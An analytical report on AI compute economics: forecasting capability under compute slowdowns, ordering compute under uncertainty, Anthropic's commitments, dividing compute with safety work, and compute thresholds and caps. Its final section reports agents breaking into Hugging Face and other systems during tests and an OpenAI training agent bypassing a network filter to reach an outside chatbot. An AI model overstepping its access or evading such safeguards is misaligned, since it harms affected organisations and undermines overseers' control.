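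The doubling is consistent with very different values of r, depending on how much research labour AI has added. As a rough illustration, suppose that a is 0.5 and that compute did not contribute to the speed-up. If AI multiplied research labour by 4, a doubled pace implies that r is 0 and there is no cap. If AI multiplied it by 12, r would be about −0.8 and the cap about 2.3, so Anthropic would already be close to its limit.

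Both numbers come from staff surveys. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a median answer of about fourfold from 130 research staff in March 2026. In October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. METR called the October answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought in informal polls. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and question framing.

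How developers use their compute gives a better idea of what they believe. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. That is a doubling about every 27 days, close to Epoch AI's finding that the value of OpenAI researchers' agent use doubled monthly. Chips that run agents can't run experiments at the same time, so OpenAI apparently thought the extra labour was worth giving up some experiments. But it didn't publish the share itself, which could have risen from 0.1% to 10%, leaving most research compute for experiments, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would mean a very different way of doing research.

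### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. The effects of labour and compute are hard to separate in historical records because laboratories increased both at once. A laboratory could separate them by randomly giving some research teams twice the compute, some twice the staff, some both and some neither, then comparing how much each team improved its methods.

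Cunningham and colleagues consider this trial expensive and suggest asking research managers to estimate the results instead. If doubling both inputs doubles the pace of progress, the value of r follows from a simple equation. Call the pace after doubling only labour P, and the pace after doubling only compute Q:

P^r + Q^r = 1 + 2^r

Suppose managers say that P is 1.30 and Q is 1.50. The equation gives an r of −0.22, and the formula gives a cap of about 10 times the present pace. If they say that P is 1.35 instead, r is 0.11 and there is no cap. Few managers could judge the effect of doubling the staff to within 5%, so such a survey would be useful only if the answers strongly favored one conclusion.

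A much larger change in labour would make the effect easier to see. Laboratories can't hire 1,000 times as many people for a trial, but they could give some teams 1,000 times as many AI agents while keeping the teams' compute for experiments fixed. Going from 10 to 1,000 times the labour doubles the pace if r is −0.4 and multiplies it by ten if r is 0. The trial would have to run long enough for teams to learn how to use the agents, and its results would apply only to the kinds of work the agents can do.

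METR has run a related test on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. This suggests that adding more agents of the same quality soon brings little further gain. But the agents' spending covered both their own running costs and the chips for their experiments, so we can't tell which of the two ran short. The agents' results also come from a single run.

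Trials that take AI away from people can underestimate its benefit. In early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. When METR (2026) repeated the study with some of the same programmers, they took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new study may have missed the programmers and tasks with the most to gain, which would make the benefit look too small. Varying teams' compute would avoid this problem, since everyone could keep using AI.

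Laboratories may already have the data to settle the dispute over frontier-size experiments. If experiments that use a thousandth of the compute of the largest run reliably predict which methods work at full size, a laboratory can test 1,000 methods with the compute of one full-size run. It could check whether small experiments are this reliable by looking at methods it has already tested at both sizes and counting how often the best one in small runs was also the best in large ones.

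## Forecasting capability if compute growth slows

The usual way to forecast AI capability is to plot past results against the date and extend the line. For example, METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Suppose the horizon is now 16 hours and we want to know when it will reach 160 hours, about a month's work. A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, which would take about 23 months at that rate.

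Models have improved over time because developers bought more compute and hired more researchers each year. The trend will continue only if they keep adding both at the same rate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) criticizes METR's own extrapolation on these grounds. Slower growth in compute or hiring could slow the trend, while AI that speeds up research could accelerate it.

### A model that links time horizon to compute

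To turn a supply forecast into a capability forecast, we need a formula that connects the two. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from this one:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. They then take the equation for algorithmic progress from the previous section and treat experiment compute, E, as the only research effort:

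dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here 1 − β replaces φ, so a higher β means that improvements become harder to find more quickly. If E grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually does too:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

"Growth" here means growth of the logarithm, so a quantity that quadruples each year grows twice as fast as one that doubles. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research and development (R&D) compute, the formulas combine into:

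growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take a value of 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work. Ten times the R&D compute then multiplies the horizon by about 7.7. Larger training runs contribute a factor of 2.8, and the better methods found through experiments contribute 2.7.

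The forecast is reliable only if γ stays constant as compute grows. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same methods, so they differ mainly in compute. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within families, or 95% after a correction for models trained with an inefficient balance of model size and training text. But the curve flattened slightly at the top, and many of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

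There is weaker evidence that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress. Compute growth did not slow for long between 2019 and 2025, so we can't tell from those years whether algorithmic progress would slow with it.

### What happens when compute growth halves

Under this model, a simple rule converts one forecast into the other:

new time to milestone = old time × (old growth ÷ new growth)

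If compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year, the logarithm of compute grows half as fast, and the tenfold rise in time horizon takes 47 months instead of 23. If growth slows only to threefold a year, the rise takes 29 months.

A later slowdown delays only the progress that remains. If growth halves after 12 months, the remaining 11 months of progress take about 23 months, and agents reach the milestone after just under three years. Distant milestones are therefore delayed more than near ones.

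### The delays under OpenAI's projection

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI. They reconstructed its past R&D compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then used the company's spending forecasts to 2030, which The Information had reported in September 2025. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep rising at the historical pace and that, after 2030, compute would grow at its 2029–2030 rate. On this projection, compute follows its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

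| Milestone | Delay compared with the simple trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | About 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | About 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if γ falls as compute grows | 7 years |

The dates for one-month tasks imply that growth after 2028 is about a fifth to a third of its earlier pace. Models reach 80% success on tasks of a given length later than they reach 50%, so more of the progress needed for 80% happens after growth slows. At a quarter of the earlier pace, a one-year gap between the two milestones becomes four years, which adds three years to the delay for 80% success.

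The last row shows how fragile the results are. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to fall because the Llama and Qwen curves had flattened a little, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. This slight flattening in data from two model families therefore affects the forecast more than most disagreements about chip supply do.

OpenAI's plans have also changed. It had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and now aims for 30 by 2030, or growth of about 1.7-fold a year. If computation per watt rises 28% to 43% a year, the range given earlier, OpenAI's compute would grow 2.2- to 2.5-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues found that its R&D compute had grown at nearly the same rate as the time horizon, about 3.3-fold a year. If research keeps its share of the new capacity, the 23-month milestone would take 30 to 35 months. This slowdown is much milder, but OpenAI still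 has to finance and build most of the capacity.

### Nesov's argument from money

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, forecasts a sharper slowdown based on how long spending can keep rising. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on roughly 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The system planned for OpenAI in 2026 would have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips and about 160 times the computing power, which implies that computing power grows 3.55-fold a year.

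Most of that growth comes from spending, which rises about 2.35-fold a year. The rest comes from cheaper computation, since a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much each year. At this pace, a leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the first barely plausible and the second out of reach unless AI has become an enormous commercial success. If spending stops growing, compute grows only 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would then take 22 years instead of six.

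In the comments on the post, one reader argued that chip production and chip design would together allow growth of about 1.56-fold a year. Nesov accepted a similar rate, assuming the largest companies' spending would still rise about 10% a year. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045 instead of 2050, and growth would be about three times slower than before 2028 instead of nearly four times slower. Another reader suggested that growth could instead be weaker, because chipmakers with flat sales would spend less on research and the price of computation would fall more slowly.

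Nesov also expected each increase in compute to improve models less after 2028, because developers would run out of human-written text. A model trained on the $140 billion system might need 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest public collection of web pages had about 240 trillion. This part of the argument is now weaker than the rest, because developers generate much of their training data with models.

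Nesov didn't particularly expect this slowdown but couldn't rule it out. The slowdown depends on AI failing to earn enough to justify larger systems. Anthropic's annualised revenue has since passed $47 billion, which makes a halt in spending at exactly that point less likely, though investors could still lose confidence.

### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, gives much earlier dates. It forecasts when a leading company will have an "automated coder", AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that they now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo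 had also lowered the 80%-success time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

The group's August 2026 update moved the forecasts slightly earlier and clarified that they describe what would happen if progress went as fast as is technically feasible, for example without government action to slow it down. A forecast of when automated coders will actually arrive also has to account for the chance of such delays.

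The AI Futures Project assumes that growth in compute and staff slows in the later years of its forecasts, which is one reason they allow for very late dates. The slowdown has less effect on the median dates because they fall close to its start. If a company builds an automated coder in mid-2028, a shortage of compute in 2029 can't delay it. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, gives a 40% chance that automated coders arrive after January 2030, and in those cases the slowdown could have a large effect.

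The forecasts also differ because the AI Futures model lets AI speed up research, while Whitfill and colleagues assume that research is limited by experiment compute. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so their model can't be used as evidence against one.

### If algorithms improve without more compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 37. Training compute grew at a similar rate, so each contributed about half the growth in effective compute. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate after compute growth slowed, only the half that came from compute would shrink. The table shows how many months the tenfold rise in time horizon would take under each assumption.

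| Growth of compute | Algorithms slow with compute | Algorithms keep their old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 23 months | 23 months |
| Half as fast | 47 | 31 |
| Nesov's revised slowdown (1.55-fold a year) | 67 | 35 |
| Nesov's original slowdown (1.4-fold a year) | 88 | 37 |

The difference is large enough to shorten a delay from more than five years to 14 months. The true figure probably lies between the columns, because researchers contribute ideas but also need chips to test them. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their model, with staff numbers growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. That small change depends on how easily researchers can replace experiments, which the previous section left open.

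Recent progress doesn't fit a strict proportional rule well. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. At Anthropic, METR found that capability growth had sped up without faster growth in training compute. If γ is still 0.45 and training compute grows fourfold a year, a horizon that doubles every four months implies that efficiency grows about 24-fold a year. Algorithms would then account for 70% of the growth in effective compute, and a forecast would depend even more on whether improving them requires more chips. The forum post predicts that the faster pace will end once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending, so part of the speed-up may be temporary.

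Even an algorithm that needs no new experiments has to be built into a new model, and training that model takes compute. The AI Futures Project added this training step to its forecasting model in August, and the change somewhat slowed the predicted progress after full automation.

### How developers could postpone the slowdown

A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's for a few years if the developer takes a larger share of the total. AI 2027 projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year until the end of 2027, because the world's total would grow 2.25-fold a year and the company's share 1.5-fold. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects the world's growth to fall to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because of limits on the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. At that rate, a company whose share still grew 1.5-fold a year would increase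 its compute 1.9-fold a year.

Developers can also move compute from experiments to training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the move also leads to worse algorithms because developers run fewer experiments. If final training runs rose from 10% to 50% of R&D compute, training compute would rise fivefold and experiment compute would fall by 44%. With their values for γ and λ/β, the horizon would eventually be about 60% longer. That equals five months of progress at the old pace, or 19 months at a quarter of that pace, but a developer can make the move only once.

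The effects of a slowdown may also take time to appear. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this lag because, in their equations, algorithmic progress adjusts to a new growth rate within months. One reader of Nesov's post expected a much longer lag, since developers would learn to use their existing chips and staff better. This reader thought that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032. There is no past slowdown against which to test either estimate.

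### A measure near its ceiling

By 2026, METR's tests had become too easy for the best models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks in January, but the newest models already failed relatively few of them. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

When few tasks separate the best models, their measured time horizons depend more on how analysts process the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake whose correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% but changed older ones less. A 20% error moves a forecast by only about two months if horizons double every seven months. Not knowing whether a model's horizon is 16 or 64 hours matters much more. If horizons double every four months, the 160-hour milestone is 13 months away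 from a 16-hour horizon but five months away from a 64-hour one. A flattening trend could also come from a lack of harder tasks, so the measure may fail to reveal a compute slowdown.

The AI Futures Project now gives most weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers at leading companies. Kokotajlo estimates that these programmers work twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive around May 2028. A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gives a similar date.

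This agreement supports the forecast only modestly. The forecasters chose many of the inputs themselves and acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Estimates of the speed-up rely partly on surveys of staff, who may overrate their tools. The simple 21-month calculation also extends a trend over time, so it has the same weakness as METR's line. The full model avoids this by making the speed-up depend on effective compute, which grows more slowly when chip supply grows more slowly.

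## Buying, dividing and capping compute under uncertainty

AI developers have to order most of their computing capacity one or two years before they know how much they will need. They may have to turn customers away or fall behind in research if they order too little, or pay for chips that earn nothing if they order too much. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, says he spends 30% to 40% of his time on compute decisions (Phillips, 2026, *Anthropic’s CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company*).

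### How much to order

This is a version of the newsvendor problem, which takes its name from newspaper sellers, who must buy their papers before they know how many people will want one. Let cu be the profit lost for each unit the developer is short, co the money lost on each unit it doesn't use, and F the probability that demand stays within the order. One more unit then gains cu with probability 1 − F and loses co with probability F, so it is worth ordering as long as:

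(1 − F) × cu > F × co

The developer should therefore increase its order until:

F = cu/(cu + co)

Suppose a gigawatt of capacity costs $10 billion for a year and brings in $25 billion if customers use it. The developer loses $15 billion of profit for each gigawatt it is short and $10 billion for each gigawatt that goes unused, so the ratio is 15/(15 + 10), or 0.6. The developer thinks demand will be 4, 8 or 16 gigawatts.

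| Order | Profit if demand is 4 GW (30% chance) | If 8 GW (50%) | If 16 GW (20%) | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GW | $60 billion | $60 billion | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| 8 GW | $20 billion | $120 billion | $120 billion | $90 billion |
| 16 GW | −$60 billion | $40 billion | $240 billion | $50 billion |

An order of 4 gigawatts has a 30% chance of covering demand, and an order of 8 gigawatts has an 80% chance. The rule is to choose the smallest order with at least a 60% chance, which is 8 gigawatts. The developer still has a 20% chance of running short with that order, so a shortage doesn't prove that it ordered badly.

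The best amount of compute to order depends as much on costs and margins as on the demand forecast. The next table uses the same three scenarios and changes only the losses.

| Situation | cu | co | Ratio | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $15 billion | $10 billion | 0.60 | 8 GW |
| Customers pay more | $45 billion | $10 billion | 0.82 | 16 GW |
| The developer can rent extra capacity late for $14 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion | 0.29 | 4 GW |
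| The developer can cancel unused capacity after three months | $15 billion | $2.5 billion | 0.86 | 16 GW |

The third row assumes that late capacity is available. In a real shortage, other developers are looking for it at the same time, so relying on it could be a mistake.

### Anthropic's cone of uncertainty

In December 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei described his company's future need for compute as a "cone of uncertainty", which creates a risk of spending either too much or too little (DealBook Summit, *Anthropic Chief Executive Has A.I. Bubble ‘Concerns’*). The cone is wide because growth compounds, a point Rao also makes about weekly and monthly growth rates. For example, demand that grows 4% a week rises 59-fold in two years, compared with 160-fold at 5% a week.

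Amodei also said that the size of the safety buffer depends on his margins, as the newsvendor rule implies. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* quotes him as wanting to be "confident even in the 10th percentile scenario". He probably meant that Anthropic should survive if demand turned out that low, not that it should order only as much compute as it would need in that scenario. The newsvendor rule would justify ordering so little only if an unused unit cost nine times as much as a missing one.

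The rule maximises average profit and gives no extra weight to a loss that would bankrupt the company, so avoiding bankruptcy has to be a separate condition. In the first example, a developer with $20 billion in cash could order at most 12 gigawatts and still pay its bills if demand were only 4. It would earn $60 billion on the 4 gigawatts it used and lose $80 billion on the other 8, a net loss equal to its cash.

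In a February 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why he didn't buy more compute if extremely capable AI was close. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and could in theory pass $1 trillion by the time new data centres opened. But Amodei said that nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy if it bought $1 trillion of compute a year and its revenue reached only $800 billion (Fortune, 2026). He added that growing fivefold a year instead of tenfold would be enough to bankrupt the company (The Decoder, 2026). Starting from $10 billion, revenue would reach $1 trillion after two years of tenfold growth but only $250 billion after two years of fivefold growth.

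By then Anthropic had made the opposite mistake. Late in 2025 it was running out of computing power, largely because Claude Code had become so popular, and it limited free use and raised some prices. The Indian Express describes the search for capacity that followed. Anthropic became willing to use sites as small as 50 megawatts. When the builder of a data centre in New York State had to compete with a football stadium for electricians, the builder and Anthropic sought electricians from other areas, which made the project more expensive. Such costs are part of cu.

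### The $895.4 billion of commitments

By 30 September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, under contracts that run until 2045. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), an analysis of the company's stock-market prospectus, adds that Anthropic might pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without fixed amounts.

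The press also reported smaller totals, which measure different things. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) uses a figure from an earlier draft of the prospectus that covers six partners. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates about $800 billion by adding up the contracts named in the public prospectus. This sum mixes minimum and maximum payments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating a similar total as a fixed debt.

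How much an unused chip costs depends on the contract. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and pay any shortfall, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Its agreement with SpaceXAI could cost up to $120.5 billion, but after early 2027 either side can end it with 90 days' notice. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, that notice period would cost Anthropic about $9 billion. The SpaceXAI contract is therefore much less risky per dollar, though SpaceXAI could also withdraw the chips when Anthropic needs them most.

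Tom's Hardware's figures also allow a rough estimate of Anthropic's ratio, cu/(cu + co). In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept 2% of its revenue after the costs of serving customers, partners' fees and marketing, or about 2 cents for each dollar it spent on serving. A year later it kept 66%, or about $4.50 per dollar spent on serving. If every dollar spent on unused capacity is lost, the ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.82 in one year.

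The rise in margins helps explain why Anthropic became so much bolder. It also shows that current margins can be a very poor guide for Anthropic, which buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The margin in early 2025 would have justified ordering almost nothing for mid-2026, when each extra dollar of capacity turned out to be very profitable. The 0.82 could be just as misleading for 2028, because it is an average and the next customers may pay less than the present ones. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) argues that several models can already do most business work equally well, so customers choose the cheapest.

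Anthropic is in little danger of running out of money soon. It has to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments within 12 months, and it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In November it raised about $105 billion by selling shares. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. Anthropic's funds would cover these contracts for about two years without any revenue, though it also has staff and other bills to pay.

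Whether Anthropic can meet its commitments in later years depends on how fast its revenue grows. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion a year, up 47% from the second quarter, when it had more than doubled. The company reportedly forecasts $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. Revenue would reach that annual rate in about three quarters if it kept growing 47% a quarter, but not until mid-2029 if it grew 10% a quarter. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), demand for Claude Code may be close to saturation, in which case Anthropic could struggle to meet its commitments.

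### Dividing compute inside a company

If customers don't want all of a developer's compute, the developer can use the rest for research. This lowers co, although research doesn't immediately bring in revenue to cover the rent. The right amount to order therefore also depends on how the developer divides its compute between customers, training, experiments and safety work.

A developer divides compute best when the last chip-hour adds the same value in every use. Otherwise, it could gain by moving chip-hours to a use where they add more. Suppose each use has a weight w, and its value grows as w times the natural logarithm of x, its percentage share of compute. One more percentage point then adds about w/x.

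| Use | Weight | Best share | Gain per extra point | A different division | Gain per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 4 | 40% | 0.10 | 40% | 0.10 |
| Training | 3 | 30% | 0.10 | 30% | 0.10 |
| Experiments | 2 | 20% | 0.10 | 28% | 0.07 |
| Safety work | 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 2% | 0.50 |

Safety work has the lowest weight, but in the second division extra compute adds most to safety work because it has so little. To divide compute, the developer therefore needs to compare how much each use would gain from slightly more, rather than ask which use matters most.

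It is very hard to compare the value of compute across its uses. Serving customers brings in revenue within weeks, while a training run may take a year to produce any, and most experiments fail. The uses also depend on one another, since a better model makes each chip that serves customers more valuable. When safety work succeeds, nobody observes the harm it prevented. Much of that harm would have fallen on people outside the company, so a developer that counts only its own profits will probably give safety work too little compute.

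Safety work may also be short of people rather than compute. After the share sale, Amodei said that the company would have to devote even more of its talent to checking that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If too few people can do that checking, extra chips will help little.

Companies disclose only roughly how they divide their compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27% of this went to paying customers, down from at most 44% a year earlier, and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. OpenAI's split in 2025 was about half and half. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides who gets it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) notes that the company's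 prospectus lists failing to direct compute effectively as a risk.

Anthropic had unmet demand from customers throughout this period, and serving customers brought in about $4.50 of profit per dollar spent. If it was dividing its compute well, it must have expected at least that return from the last dollar it spent on research. That is plausible if the company's future depends on research. thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. But the $4.50 is an average, and the next customer may have brought in much less, so we can't tell from these figures whether Anthropic divided its compute well.

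### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known public promise about dividing compute. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years.

The promise was much smaller than it sounds because it covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not 20% of what it would have later. If OpenAI's capacity then grew fourfold a year, close to its actual pace in 2024 and 2025, a fifth of the original capacity running for all four years would be about 0.4% of the compute available to OpenAI over that time. The announcement left unclear whether "secured" included capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If it did, the percentage would be higher.

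The team apparently didn't get even that. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, within a year of the announcement, as both leaders left. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, cited unnamed sources who said that the team never received the promised share and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI published no figures that would confirm or refute this. For outsiders to check such a pledge, it would have to state the total, the period and what counts as safety work, and the company would have to report regularly how much compute it used for that work.

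### Compute thresholds in law

Governments use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) also uses 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. At the mid-range costs given at the start of this report, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $22 million and 10²⁶ about $225 million.

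Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) add that large groups of chips are hard to hide, governments can deny people access to chips, and only a few companies make them. Algorithms have none of these properties, and someone can copy them onto a memory stick.

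*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, that drop will take only one year. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind. Even within one company, ranking models by compute can give the wrong order of capability, as with GPT-5 and GPT-4.5.

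Inference compute creates another gap, because a model just under the threshold can use longer reasoning or many attempts to do things that lawmakers expected only from models above it. Training a small model on a large one's outputs, as with DistilBERT, also keeps the counted compute low.

Heim and Koessler (2024) accept much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They defend thresholds as a first filter to select models for closer examination, after which tests of the model itself determine what its developer must do. A threshold used this way can misclassify some models and still save regulators from examining thousands of small ones. But it doesn't catch a dangerous model below the threshold, because no one would examine it.

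A stronger reply comes from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which argues that better algorithms help large developers as well as small ones. The developers with the most compute will usually discover a dangerous capability first, and others will reach it later at lower cost. A threshold on the largest training runs therefore gives governments some warning. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute follows about two years behind if efficiency triples each year, and one year behind if it rises tenfold each year.

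Regulators can also lower the training threshold as training becomes more efficient, but each reduction brings in more companies, until ordinary businesses and universities fall under rules meant for a few laboratories. Long reasoning and large-scale use of agents still require many chips, so rules about large data centres can cover some of what training thresholds miss.

### Proposed caps

Some people want governments to ban training above a compute limit rather than just scrutinise it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a maximum of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running one. The limit on running speed directly addresses the objection about inference. It equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100 chips, or a third of Colossus 1.

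The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much lower training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At a utilisation of 0.25, 16 H100s would need about eight years to reach the limit, so smaller secret clusters would pose little danger for a while. Because better algorithms would allow more capable models to be trained within the limit, the proposal also restricts research on them. This addresses the problem in principle, but inspectors would find it far harder to detect a few people working on an idea than a data centre.

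A cap's value depends on how much time it buys. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that training compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold a year. If a cap stopped compute from growing but efficiency kept its pace, the delays would be:

| Increase in effective compute | Without a cap | With a cap | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 100-fold | 1.9 years | 4.2 years | 2.3 years |

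The gain would be larger if algorithms improved more slowly without more chips, but nobody has yet measured well whether they do. Even these modest figures match what Amodei asked for in September 2026. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that he wrote that an "extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment.

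Large data centres are visible long before they open, so even without any law, governments can see roughly how much compute the leading developers will have next year. This gives safety planners some time to prepare. But a developer can get more compute without building anything, as Anthropic did when it rented all of Colossus 1. A planner who had watched only construction sites would have missed this increase.

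### When safety stops training first

In August and September 2026, developers with plenty of chips held back training for safety reasons. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

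On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training in which its most capable models could use tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

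The shadow price of compute was zero for the paused training, because another thousand chips would not have let it continue. Compute could still limit the company as a whole, since the same chips could serve customers or run safer experiments. Neither company published how it used its chips during the pause.

Long contracts make such pauses more expensive. Anthropic has $69.8 billion of payments due within a year, or about $190 million a day, and owes most of it whether or not it trains anything. If customers are waiting during a pause, it can rent them the chips and lose much less, but if demand is weak, the chips sit idle. After the share sale, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. But thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry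 does too.

A developer that takes possible pauses seriously should include them in its demand scenarios when it orders compute. In the first example, suppose there is also a 30% chance that safety problems limit use to 4 gigawatts, whatever customers want. The probability that 4 gigawatts is enough then rises from 30% to 51%. That is still below 60%, so the best order remains 8 gigawatts. If the chance of such a limit were 45%, the best order would fall to 4 gigawatts.
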